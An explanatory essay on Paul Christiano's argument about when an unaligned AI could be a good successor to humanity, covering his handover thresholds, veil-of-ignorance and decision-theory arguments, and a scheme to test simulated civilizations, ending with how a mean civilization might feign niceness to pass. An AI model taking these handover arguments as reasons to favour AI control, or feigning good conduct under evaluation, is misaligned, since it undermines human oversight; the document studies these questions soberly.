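# Paul Christiano's "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" and the question of good successors

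## What is a good successor, and why does Christiano still prefer aligned AI?

In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", a 2018 essay posted to the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers whether a future under AI systems that do not serve human wishes could still be good, and which systems could make it so. The question is peripheral to his main work on AI alignment. He finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn from data, in 2017, then joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. When Filan (2021) interviewed him, he was at the Alignment Research Center, still working on ways to align future systems with human interests.

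Christiano begins the essay by supposing that AI systems built by humans have spread through the universe and achieved their goals. He sees two quite different reasons this could be good. The AI might be doing what we want, so that its success is also ours, or it might be flourishing on its own terms, in a way we can endorse even though nobody asked for it. He spends most of his time on the first possibility, but this essay is about the second.

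Christiano thinks it is far too trusting to be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as many people feel we should be. He also rejects the opposite view, which he often met among alignment researchers, that no unaligned AI would be an acceptable successor. He argues against this second view using the golden rule and a thought experiment about simulated civilizations.

### Trying to do what we want

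Christiano uses "aligned" in a narrow sense, which he had set out in another essay in April 2018. An AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In his example, an AI buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. Researchers now call this intent alignment.

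The definition concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and skill. An aligned assistant can misread an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching it more about the operator would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano admitted that the definition is very imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what it means for a person to "want" something. In this usage, an unaligned AI pursues aims of its own but need not be hostile.

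Some readers of the essay on successors thought that this made the question confused. One argued that we use our own values to judge which futures are worthwhile, so anyone who would hand the universe to an alien AI must expect its values to resemble ours. The AI would then be aligned, however it came to have those values. When another reader pointed out that Christiano defines alignment narrowly, the objector answered that we care about what the AI does, and that its intentions matter only as a guide to that.

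Much of this is correct, and Christiano can accept it. We can only judge whether a future is good by our own values. Some researchers also use "outcome alignment" to mean that an AI's effects match what is good, which makes an unaligned good successor almost a contradiction in terms. But an aligned AI still differs from an unaligned good successor, whatever terms we use. Imagine two AIs that fill a galaxy with the same joyful civilizations, one because its operators want that and the other because it happens to like such civilizations itself. Suppose the operators then think for a thousand years and conclude that they were seriously mistaken about what makes a life go well. The aligned AI would change course, but the other would carry on because its conduct never depended on what anyone else wanted.

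An AI that is trying to do what we want can still bring about something terrible if it is incompetent. It is also possible for an AI to bring about something we value without caring what we want. Christiano notes that a competent aligned AI is automatically an acceptable successor, since "handing it the keys" gives up no control over the universe. It is harder to judge whether an unaligned AI would be an acceptable successor.

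### How high the bar is

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Let a future under aligned AI be worth 1, let the universe after human extinction be worth E, and let the future under the candidate be worth V. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × E, and the candidate qualifies if

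V > 0.9 + 0.1E.

If the universe without us would be worthless, E is 0 and V must exceed 0.9. But other life might evolve or arrive and use the galaxies we left empty. If that life would do half as well as we would with aligned AI, E is 0.5 and V must exceed 0.95. Subtracting E from both sides gives V − E > 0.9(1 − E), which means a good successor must achieve more than nine tenths of the difference in value between extinction and success with aligned AI.

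E matters even more at the bottom of the scale. If E is 0.5, an AI that spreads everywhere and creates nothing of value does more harm than extinction would, because it takes up space that others would have used. One commenter on the essay agreed, calling such an AI much worse than a nuclear war that killed us all. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts by an AI researcher, a reader replied that misaligned AI is probably somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilization from Earth, because aliens might exist, and considerably better than a universe whose distant resources nobody ever puts to much use. That would put V between 0 and E. Both views depend on guesses about aliens as well as AI, and no one has good evidence about either.

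Christiano does not explain why he chose 10%. With a different chance of extinction p, the bar becomes 1 − p(1 − E), so if p were 50% and E were 0, it would drop to 0.5. "Good successor" is therefore a high standard, and an AI can fall short of it and still be the better choice. If trying to build aligned AI carried a 30% risk of extinction and E were 0, the attempt would be worth 0.7, and an AI worth 0.8 would be preferable without being a good successor. The gamble also has only two outcomes, whereas a real attempt at alignment could end with a bad unaligned AI in charge.

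The formula also doesn't measure what happens to people on Earth. Christiano says he is thinking mostly about the rest of the universe, and about whether we would appreciate what our successors did with the other stars and galaxies. An AI could use distant galaxies well and still treat the present population badly, so anyone who gives special weight to people now alive would have to consider their treatment separately before handing anything over.

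The definition also doesn't specify which features of an AI would make V high. One commenter suggested testing whether you could imagine wanting what the AI wants if only inessential facts about you were different. As the commenter conceded, this test doesn't settle which facts are essential, and some successors might be good even though we could not imagine wanting what they want.

### Deserving concern and having good aims

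People often come to the trusting view of AI descendants out of sympathy for them, and Christiano thinks this conflates two questions. One is whether an AI is a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. The other is whether its preferences are good ones to satisfy. He allows that the two may be related in some complex and subtle way, but an AI could have either property without the other. If an AI feels pain and wants only to turn every planet into paperclips, it is a moral patient and tormenting it would be wrong, but its aims are worthless and it would be foolish to give it control of the galaxies. An AI with no inner life couldn't be wronged, but it could still have excellent preferences, such as filling those galaxies with happy and varied creatures.

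Christiano holds that the second property matters most for the long-run future, because an AI in control of the universe decides what fills it, and its own experiences are a small part of the total. A commenter on the essay extended this argument, saying that if an AI wants some kind of object, and those objects happen to be conscious and enjoy themselves, the amount of good will probably still be tiny compared with what was possible, because no one is aiming for it.

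Christiano worries that compassionate people will argue well that we should care about the welfare of AI, and in doing so will also argue, without noticing, that we should be happy with whatever AI chooses to do. He attributes part of the confusion to people comparing AI systems to children and picturing them spreading through space and making some strange machine equivalent of art. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, and to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximizing some strange equivalent of profit. He considers neither comparison remotely accurate, but uses the second to make the first less persuasive.

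Commercial pressure could make the mistake worse. Developers will be able to optimize systems to attract sympathy, so a PepsiCo-like AI might be much better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. If we sympathize with whatever looks sympathetic, we lose the ability to steer towards AI that deserves sympathy. Christiano also acknowledges the opposite danger, since humans can be terrible to creatures that deserve better. To avoid both, he proposes studying what the systems are like and acting compassionately while we remain unsure.

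These questions are distinct but connected in practice. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that the danger of creating unaligned AI and the danger of mistreating AI interact, and that if we create systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both. Christiano's preference for aligned AI assumes that aligned systems can serve us while we make up our minds, but if those systems are moral patients, the delay may harm them.

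### Why aligned AI comes first

Christiano writes that we should strongly prefer to build an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. His main reason is option value, the worth of keeping a decision open until more is known. We do not have satisfactory answers about what kinds of life are worth creating, and he sees no indication that we will have them before we build powerful AI. An aligned AI lets us keep thinking about the question and hand over control later if that turns out to be best. He points out that both sides can want a universe eventually full of morally valuable AI, but they disagree about whether to hand it to whatever kind of AI we can build today.

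Waiting can be better than handing over control immediately, even when the successor looks attractive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best use humans would otherwise make of the universe is worth 80, and that a candidate AI's future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 70. The candidate's future is worth 85 on average, so anyone who had to choose today should hand over. But someone who could first find out which kind of candidate it is would hand over only if its future were worth 100, and would otherwise keep control and get 80. The average result would then be 90.

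The gain from waiting depends on reflection finding the answer and on people acting on it. Someone who expected humans to waste their centuries of thought, or a tyrant to end them, would value waiting much less. Christiano writes that no law makes the universe tend towards goodness and that greater intelligence does not imply greater moral value, so he concludes that we must do the work of reflection ourselves. A handover is also irreversible. Christiano says he is "a bit scared of this topic" because we get to build AI only once, so people who merely hoped for the best would have no chance to correct their mistake.

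Christiano still considers unaligned successors because building an aligned AI may prove too difficult, in which case he regards an unaligned good successor as "a plausible Plan B". By the formula, if a failed attempt at alignment would mean extinction, a good successor is the better choice, at least for the distant universe, whenever the attempt has no more than a 90% chance of success. But someone would have to know that the AI was a good successor.

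Christiano judged that very little work had gone into the question of which AIs would be good successors, even compared with work on alignment. He noted that it is a separate problem from alignment and might be much easier or much harder. He called it neglected and time-sensitive, and his best guess was that it was the highest-impact question in moral philosophy at the time. This ranking surprised one commenter. Another offered an explanation that fits the rest of the essay: most questions in moral philosophy can wait until aligned AI gives us time to answer them, but we would need the answer to this one if alignment fails.

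### The handover in the 2023 interview

In 2023, five years after the essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* whether we would really want superhuman AIs to remain "enslaved forever", and what would convince him that it was time to hand over to them. Christiano answered that the social transition should be separated from the technological one. AI development happens over a few years unless people coordinate to slow it, but humans would naturally want to spread the collective decision about what should come after us over generations. He therefore argued that we should build AI in a way that does not force this decision, which probably means building systems to which we are happy to delegate jobs such as running a company. He said that nobody should be building the technology if the only way to cope with it is to be ready to hand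 it the world.

Patel thought Christiano's own standard mattered because Christiano then sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would come to choose most of the AI company's board. Christiano said he would be unhappy if Anthropic simply decided whether humanity was ready for machines to replace it, and he did not want to decide himself either. He thought people inside a company should nearly always conclude that humanity is not ready, because most of humanity is not taking part in the discussion. If most people did want machines to replace them, he would consider that a legitimate position, though a complicated one that he would not want to push.

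Christiano thought it unlikely that in a hundred years he would be happy to discard humans and start afresh with machines, and he guessed that most people would need "subjectively longer than that". The word "subjectively" matters if AI packs a great deal of thinking into little calendar time. He trusts a process he understands, in which people deliberate, raise children and try to have each generation do a little better than the last. He likes humans now more than those of 500 years ago, and those more than the humans of 5,000 years before them. He does not see a system that "random people at OpenAI" had shaped out of web text and whatever made money as a substitute for that process.

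He also discussed how waiting could harm the AIs. He told Patel there is a significant chance that we will eventually have systems whose mistreatment is a very serious matter. He thought the best path would be to build cognitive tools that are no more moral patients than a calculator is. He most disliked the outcome in which companies acknowledge that their systems are persons and keep making vast numbers of them for profit. If developers cannot tell which kind of system they have, his "plan A" is for them to stop building until they can. This partly answers the difficulty that Bradley and Saad describe, but it works only if useful systems without morally important inner lives are possible, or if developers are willing to stop.

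In the 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano mostly applies his 2018 position. He still wants to keep humans in control because it preserves option value, and he still leaves room for an eventual handover. He adds a view on who may decide on a handover and roughly how long it should take. His one real change is in what to do if alignment proves too hard. In 2018 he proposed an unaligned good successor as the fallback, but in 2023 he said that developers who could not avoid a hasty handover should not build the technology. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the first applies where AI development cannot be stopped and the second where it can.

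## Why might we owe control to an unaligned civilization?

Christiano's case that some unaligned AIs would be good successors starts from the golden rule, which he finds very compelling. He wants to relieve the suffering of people in abject poverty and animals in factory farms, largely because he would have wanted them to help him if their situations were reversed. They have little to offer him in return, so he doesn't think the rule's appeal comes only from the rewards of cooperation.

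Christiano would hesitate to let the people of Earth exploit the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the reasons he would object to one country exploiting another. If AI is difficult to align, he thinks our relationship with an unaligned AI may resemble our relationship with aliens. We have all the power because we got here first. We could use it to avoid building any unaligned AI, but the attempt might well end in our extinction, or in an AI that nobody is happy with. Christiano suggests that a "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to give control to something utterly alien rather than take that risk.

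One weakness of this comparison is that the people of Alpha Centauri, if there are any, already exist, whereas an AI that we never build will never exist to be wronged. Someone who thinks we have duties only to beings who exist at some time would say we owe it nothing. The objection is weaker once the developers have created the other civilization and are deciding whether to give it control, as in Christiano's thought experiment.

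Christiano would find the argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same distribution over possible civilizations as we did. If evolution ran on millions of planets like Earth and produced a wide range of civilizations, we would be one draw from that range and the AI would be another, so nothing about how the two arose would favour us. Christiano accepts that any real AI would almost certainly have different origins from ours, which makes the situation very confusing. He has a weak intuition that small differences would not matter much morally. For example, he doubts that life would be worth less if the simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones, or if the developers had chosen some of evolution's random events to favour life.

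### Behind the veil of ignorance

In a 2018 interview, Christiano explained this symmetry using the veil of ignorance, the standpoint of someone who must choose without knowing which party they will be. If humans keep control of Earth, they will satisfy the complicated drives that evolution gave them. A new process similar to evolution would produce an agent with different drives. Someone behind the veil would think they were equally likely to have the new agent's preferences or ours.

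This argument for handing over control depends on the risk of extinction. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 to whoever controls the world and 0 to the other party. If humans hand over control, someone with an even chance of being either party expects 0.5. If humans keep control and accept a 10% risk of extinction, the same person expects 0.45. Without that risk, both choices would be worth 0.5, and the veil would give us no reason to hand over control.

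The argument also depends on how much the person behind the veil forgets. Christiano acknowledged that the other civilization might be much worse than ours by our current values, and anyone judging by those values has no reason to treat the two parties as equals. He suggested that moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, should be comfortable with the handover, since they have no obvious reason to think humans are better than others at discovering such facts. His interviewer replied that humans may have done better than average, because many other agents might not have the concept of morality.

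Christiano offered an argument from decision theory for people who think there are no moral facts and care only about what they personally want. If you could have committed yourself to acting kindly before you learned what your values were, the commitment would have served those values on average. He put little weight on the more familiar argument that we should not impose our values on AI because we would have resented ancestors who tried to impose theirs on the whole future.

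### The simulated planet and the shuffle

To show that at least one kind of unaligned AI would be a good successor, Christiano describes a deliberately implausible way to build one. Developers simulate evolution on Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until it produces a civilization of intelligent creatures slightly less mature than ours. They then test whether this civilization is nice, meaning that it would give control to a suitable simulated civilization rather than risk extinction. If it passes, they show its members the real world and give them control of it.

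A reader asked how a civilization less mature than ours could also be more powerful. Christiano answered that its members would be running on computers, perhaps at a thousand times our speed, so they could quickly overtake us once they had control. They would also be safer than we are. An ecological disaster would not threaten them as it does us, and they would face an easier version of the alignment problem because the AI they built would not think much faster than they did. He compared their position to ours if we had learned to upload human brains efficiently.

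If every civilization followed this strategy, each would lose its own world and gain another from a civilization that had simulated it. Christiano calls this an interstellar shuffle, and in the interview he compared it to musical chairs. In a large enough universe, the civilizations that took part would still control as many worlds as before, with the same mix of values, and none would have had to accept a 10% chance of extinction.

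The obvious problem is that some civilizations will not take part. Christiano gives no figures, but invented ones show why he adds the test. Suppose there are 1,000 civilizations with one world each, and 400 of them are nice. If the nice ones gamble on alignment at a 10% risk of extinction, they keep 360 worlds. If they instead release simulated civilizations without testing them, only 40% of the newcomers will be nice, so nice civilizations will hold 160 of the 400 worlds. Mean ones will hold the other 240, on top of any they already had. With a perfect test, nice civilizations will hold all 400.

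The test requires developers to run more simulations. If 40% of simulated civilizations are nice, developers need an average of 2.5 simulations to find one, and if only 10% are nice, they need an average of 10. Christiano thinks the share of civilizations that would accept the deal otherwise has little effect on the calculation.

The figure of 400 also depends on the newcomers being safe after the handover. One reader worried that a simulated civilization might build its own AI, aligned or not. If each newcomer had a chance r of destroying itself, nice civilizations would end up with 400(1 − r) worlds, which is more than 360 only if r is below 10%. The scheme is therefore better than the gamble only if life on computers makes the newcomers safer than we are.

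Some people might also prefer to keep existing in their own universe, and for them the shuffle could be a moral catastrophe. Christiano is sceptical of this objection, but he admits that the scheme is "hideously intractable" as a way to make AI, and even "completely insane". He said in the interview that nobody will run it, because we cannot sample from exactly the same distribution as evolution. He uses the scheme to argue that good unaligned successors are possible, which gives us a reason to ask what other kinds there might be.

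### Why give up a world you already have?

The shuffle benefits nice civilizations as a group, but each one must give up a world it controls. Whether it should depends on its decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects, while one that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that would have looked best before it learned its own position.

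The two theories disagree about a problem called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Once you see heads, paying only loses you $100, so a causal decision theorist refuses. But before the toss, being someone who would pay had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, if Omega predicts perfectly. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this as an inconsistency in causal decision theory, since its followers would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

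Wei Dai proposed the theory that became UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and used counterfactual mugging as his first example. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact statement of a later version. A policy f assigns an action to every observation the agent could make. The agent calculates the expected utility of each policy,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

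where the sum covers every possible course of events E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. It finds the best policy before considering any observation. When an observation arrives, it takes whatever action that policy assigns. Seeing heads therefore doesn't make it reconsider whether to pay.

A civilization that knows it is outside any simulation is like someone who has seen the coin land heads. If it cedes control, it bears the loss, and the benefit goes to simulated civilizations elsewhere that share its values. UDT can still recommend ceding control, because the same policy leads other civilizations to release the simulated ones. A causal decision theorist who is certain of being outside a simulation would cede control only if the newcomers' future seemed valuable enough in itself.

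*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 commentary on Christiano's essay written partly with GPT-4, compares UDT to the veil of ignorance, since an updateless agent chooses as though it did not know whether it would be giving or receiving. The two are similar in that way, but UDT doesn't require impartiality. Even an entirely selfish agent pays Omega, because paying is part of the policy that makes it richest on average.

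Defenders of causal decision theory deny that this makes paying rational. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of another alternative to causal decision theory, describes a case with two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and a predictor puts a million dollars in the other if it expects you to take only that one. Almost everyone who takes one box becomes a millionaire, and most people who take both get only $1,000. According to the critique, taking both is still rational because it gets you $1,000 more whatever the boxes contain. A civilization certain that it is outside could likewise accept that nice civilizations do better overall but deny that it has any reason to give up its own world.

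### The selfish civilization

Christiano thinks that a similar argument should persuade a causal decision theorist, because a civilization deciding whether to release simulated aliens has little reason to be sure that it isn't simulated itself. It might be in a simulation that someone else is running to test whether it is kind. If it isn't simulated, creating the aliens may require a large sacrifice, but if it is, trying to create them is how it escapes. He concludes that being nice is probably better than a 10% risk of extinction, provided that the simulators can judge the civilization's intentions accurately.

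We can test this with a selfish civilization that assigns probability p to being inside. Let control of a real world be worth 1 to it, and let extinction or remaining in the simulation be worth 0. If it is nice, it gets 1 if it is inside and nothing if it is outside, assuming that it places no value on the aliens' future. If it gambles on alignment instead, it gets nothing if it is inside and an average of 0.9 if it is outside. Niceness therefore pays if

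p > 0.9(1 − p),

which means p must exceed about 47%. If the civilization values the aliens' future at 0.5, it loses less by ceding control. The condition becomes p > 0.4(1 − p), and p need only exceed about 29%.

The value of p depends on what share of the nice civilizations run the scheme. If all of them do, and ours is equally likely to be any of the civilizations, real or simulated, p is 50% however many are nice. In the earlier example, 400 nice civilizations run 2.5 simulations each, which makes 1,000 simulated civilizations, as many as there are real ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 real civilizations were nice, they would run 10 simulations each, again making 1,000. A p of 50% is just enough to persuade even a civilization that cares nothing for the aliens. If only half of the nice civilizations run the scheme, there are 500 simulated civilizations for every 1,000 real ones, and p falls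 to 33%. That is enough to persuade a civilization that values the aliens' future at 0.5, but not one that values it at 0.

More generally, if a fraction q of nice civilizations run the scheme and a civilization values the aliens' future at v, being nice is worthwhile when q is greater than 0.9 − v. A civilization with no concern for the aliens would need more than 90% of nice civilizations to take part, so if nobody does, it has no reason to start. UDT makes it easier to get started, because a causal decision theorist has to take q as given, while an updateless agent also considers the choices of others who reason as it does. In Wei Dai's original proposal, an agent choosing the output of its own decision procedure also takes into account every procedure that is logically equivalent to it.

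Adam Elga had already considered a selfish person in a similar position in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). A villain is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a truthful message. It says that its senders have created a duplicate of him, with exactly the same experiences, and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that the villain should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, and so should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

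To defend the equal split, Elga describes a man named Al who goes to sleep knowing that researchers will duplicate him and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. In one version, they let only Al wake if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10% chance. Al should also give heads a 10% chance if both wake and he learns that he is Al, since the researchers make the duplicate either way. These claims are consistent only if "tails and I am Al" and "tails and I am the duplicate" are equally likely when both wake. The same follows for heads.

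Critics reply that the claim about the coin already assumes the equal split it is meant to support. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk, where we know the odds, with uncertainty, where we do not, and tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases. If Weatherson is right, equal numbers of simulated and real civilizations would not by themselves make p 50%.

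Even if Elga is right, his principle doesn't directly cover Christiano's case. It applies to people in the same possible world whose experiences are indistinguishable, but the simulated civilizations would have different histories from ours. The villain also knows that his duplicate exists, whereas we have no comparable evidence that anyone is simulating us. Elga rejects as absurd the stronger principle under which we would have to consider it as likely as not that we are brains in vats. A civilization that doubts whether anyone runs the scheme can therefore keep p well below 29%, and the selfish argument then fails.

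*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) shows that a similar argument can work under favourable conditions. Before two players choose whether to cooperate, they observe a simulation of themselves playing the same game. The simulated players may observe a further simulation, and so on, until the process stops at random. Players can't tell whether they are in the real game, so each suspects that it is simulated. They can sustain cooperation in equilibrium by cooperating unless they see the opponent defect in a simulation. A player gains from defecting only in the real game, and any given player is overwhelmingly likely to be in a simulation. But in Christiano's scheme, p is at most 50% if the simulated civilizations run no simulations of their own. The simulated players also care only about what happens in the real world, whereas Christiano's selfish civilization wants to escape into it.

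### Counting kindness twice

A commenter on Christiano's essay asked whether he saw the golden rule as part of our values, so that we care about aliens for their own sake, or as a policy that a good decision-maker would follow whatever its values. The commenter warned that if we put concern for aliens into our values because of the golden rule and then also use updateless decision theory (UDT), we might count the same intuition twice and end up too nice.

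Christiano replied that the golden rule is an intuition that comes before any detailed judgments about values or decision theory, and before the distinction between them, which he found very murky. If he learned that decision theory explained the intuition, he would treat it as weaker evidence about his values, and vice versa. But he thought he might endorse some forms of double counting.

The selfish civilization shows how much this could matter. If it valued the aliens' future at 0.5, it would be nice so long as more than 40% of nice civilizations ran the scheme. But suppose it chose 0.5 only because it felt it should treat others as it would want them to treat it, and decision theory fully explained that feeling. Then it should lower the value to 0, which would raise the required share to 90%. Someone who values the aliens' future for an independent reason, such as the happiness it would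 contain, doesn't need to make this correction.

The same commenter suggested dividing good successors into two kinds. A directly good successor does things we value in the part of the universe we could reach. An indirectly good successor may do little that we value here, but our policy of giving it control "causes" an aligned AI to receive control somewhere remote, though no signal needs to pass between the two places. A simulated civilization with tastes we find worthless could be indirectly good if civilizations like it give worlds to civilizations like ours.

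Christiano agreed that the division made sense and was weakly inclined to care more about indirectly good successors. But he thought the distinction was blurry, because some of our ethical intuitions about aliens might really be conclusions of decision theory, and because it is unclear how far behind the veil of ignorance we should go. We might set aside our own values when choosing a policy, or keep them and choose a policy that leads agents with other values to serve ours. He suspected the difference between these descriptions might be only semantic.

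## Could anyone tell which civilizations would have ceded control?

Christiano's scheme depends on a test for niceness, but the definition of niceness is circular. A nice civilization gives control to a suitable simulated civilization, which is suitable only if it is nice too. A commenter on his essay explained that if we released a civilization that would hand its world to anybody, it would soon pass control to a civilization picked at random, so we might as well have picked one at random ourselves. We should therefore release only civilizations that check their own candidates, whose candidates check theirs, and so on. Each civilization has to predict others that are making the same kind of prediction.

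The commenter pictured possible civilizations as points in a network. Arrows run from each civilization to those it might hand control to, and every arrow has a probability. Other arrows lead to end states, where control stops moving because a civilization has gone extinct, built an aligned AI, or prevented unaligned AI in some other way. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current position. Each civilization has to choose its arrows so that control tends to reach good end states, even though it knows very little about the others.

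The commenter gave no figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate how mistakes accumulate. Suppose every nice civilization has a 50% chance of building aligned AI, a 2% chance of extinction and a 48% chance of handing control to another civilization. If nice civilizations only hand control to other nice ones, the chain ends in aligned AI with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02), or 96%. Suppose instead that one handover in ten goes to a mean civilization, and count that as a bad ending. The probability falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02 + 0.048), or 88%, which is worse than the gamble on alignment with its 10% risk of extinction.

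### Scheme X

Christiano replied that none of this seemed to require complicated machinery. He proposed a "scheme X", in which you release a simulated civilization with whatever probability you think it would run scheme X. If its members think of something cleverer, you can judge their idea when you see it. The commenter objected that this definition refers to itself and so would take some work to turn into a definite statement about the world. Christiano agreed that we can't define X formally, but he thought that if we watched someone building an AI, we could tell whether they were following it.

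The commenter was more worried about prediction. We understand little about how aliens would evolve or organise their societies, so predicting whether they would run scheme X might be about as hard as alignment. If we could make such predictions, we might even be able to use them to align an AI made from simulated evolution, and then we wouldn't need the scheme. Christiano replied that the aliens would be in a simulation and no smarter than we are, and that we could run the simulation and see what they did.

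But a civilization that we simulate perfectly uses less computing power than we do, and any civilization that it simulates uses even less. Perfect simulation can therefore pass control only to smaller and smaller civilizations, so the commenter concluded that we would have to predict what the aliens would do from an imperfect simulation. Stopping the simulation just before the aliens handed control to AI wouldn't be enough, because their own large computations would already be shaping what they did.

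Christiano accepted that some reasoning would have to fill the gap. But he pointed out that anyone able to rerun evolution could also run many simulations of individual aliens and groups under a wide range of conditions. The results of the aliens' own experiments would be the hardest thing to simulate, so he suggested faking them and trying every plausible result. Simulating a person who thinks they have seen the output of a computation takes about as much effort as simulating anyone else, however large the computation. We could also recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society would make the key decisions. He imagined predicting what the modern human world would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people at once.

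These replies make the test easier to run, but they don't show that it would be accurate. The aliens' responses to faked results help only if some of the fakes we try are close to the truth. The commenter saw a hint of a better method in logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. But the number of useful data points it provides grows at best with the logarithm of the size of whatever we are predicting, so a target of size one trillion would offer only twice as many as a target of size one million.

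### How programs escape the regress

Game theorists have studied a small version of this problem, in which two computer programs read each other's code and play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and consider it brittle, because two CliqueBots written slightly differently will defect against each other. The commenter on Christiano's essay suggested a similar rule for civilizations, which would pass control only within a set whose members are easy to recognise. The commenter doubted that this was the best strategy. It would also shut out civilizations that were nice in some unfamiliar way.

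A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy its choice, but if the opponent does the same, neither will ever finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's choice. When two of these programs meet, the first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright, and every program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

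The chain contains exactly n simulations with probability (1 − e)ⁿ × e, so the average is (1 − e)/e, or 19 if e is 0.05. But this method also makes the program cooperate 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects.

The chain ends because each program simulates only one other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that in a three-player game, each simulation would start an average of 2 − 2e new ones. With e at 0.05, that average is 1.9, so the simulations would multiply instead of ending. Civilizations that each examined several candidates could have the same problem.

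Oesterheld's program also makes the mistake the commenter warned about. It always cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, much as a careless civilization would release anybody. Barasz and colleagues had already designed a program that avoids this mistake and uses proofs instead of simulations. They begin with FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that they will cooperate.

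By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate itself, so S would be true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so it can also prove S, and both programs cooperate.

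FairBot still cooperates with CooperateBot, so Barasz and colleagues add a condition to make PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this check, while FairBot and other PrudentBots pass. They also prove that a program of this family needs some such check, because one that checks only how its opponent treats it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. The equivalent for civilizations would be to find out how a candidate would treat both a mean civilization and a nice one.

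The reasons for rejecting CooperateBot are different in the two cases. Barasz and colleagues think a program wastes an opportunity if it cooperates with an opponent that would cooperate regardless. They compare this to someone with a cold who infects their friends to repay the virus for not making them sicker. Christiano's scheme rejects careless civilizations because they would let mean ones take over.

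These results show that mutual checking can work between programs, but it would be much harder between civilizations. The programs receive each other's complete code, with no possibility of error or forgery. Barasz and colleagues call this notably artificial, and don't think their results apply in any straightforward way even to governments and corporations. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* says that proofs about an opponent may be impossible if it is a large neural network, and an alien society is unlikely to be easier to analyse. Oesterheld's method needs no proofs, but if civilizations used it, each of the 19 nested simulations would have to fit inside the computers of the civilization running it.

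### How accurate the test must be

Christiano gives no figure for the accuracy that the test needs, but we can derive one from the 10% risk of extinction. Suppose that every nice civilization passes the test and that a mean one in control is worth nothing. Let s be the share of simulated civilizations that are nice, and f the chance that a mean one passes. The share of released civilizations that are nice is then s/(s + (1 − s)f). This is greater than 0.9 if

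f < s/(9(1 − s)).

If 40% of civilizations are nice, the test can pass no more than about 7.4% of the mean ones. If only 10% are nice, it can pass no more than about 1.2%. The limits are looser if mean civilizations would also do some good. If they were worth half as much as nice ones, the limits would be about 17% and 2.8%.

Christiano says that the share of nice civilizations makes little difference, except that a smaller share means running more simulations. This is true only if the test is nearly perfect. When nice civilizations are rare, developers have to examine many more mean ones for each nice one they find, and they could mistake any of those mean ones for a nice one.

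These limits would be demanding for a civilization that imitated Oesterheld's program. It would release a mean candidate with probability e, so e would have to stay below 7.4% if 40% of civilizations were nice, and below 1.2% if 10% were. That would require an average of more than 12.5 nested simulations in the first case and more than 80 in the second.

### Deception and the costs of testing

A mean civilization that suspected a test would have good reason to seem nice. Christiano concedes that his argument depends on whether a civilization can look nice but ultimately defect, and *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* raises the same worry. Christiano says that developers must see what the aliens would do under realistic conditions, so the aliens have to believe they evolved naturally, even if they didn't. Developers could evolve life by some less demanding method, then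 put it in a world like ours with a plausible fossil record and sky. Christiano asks how we know that our own history and sky aren't fake.

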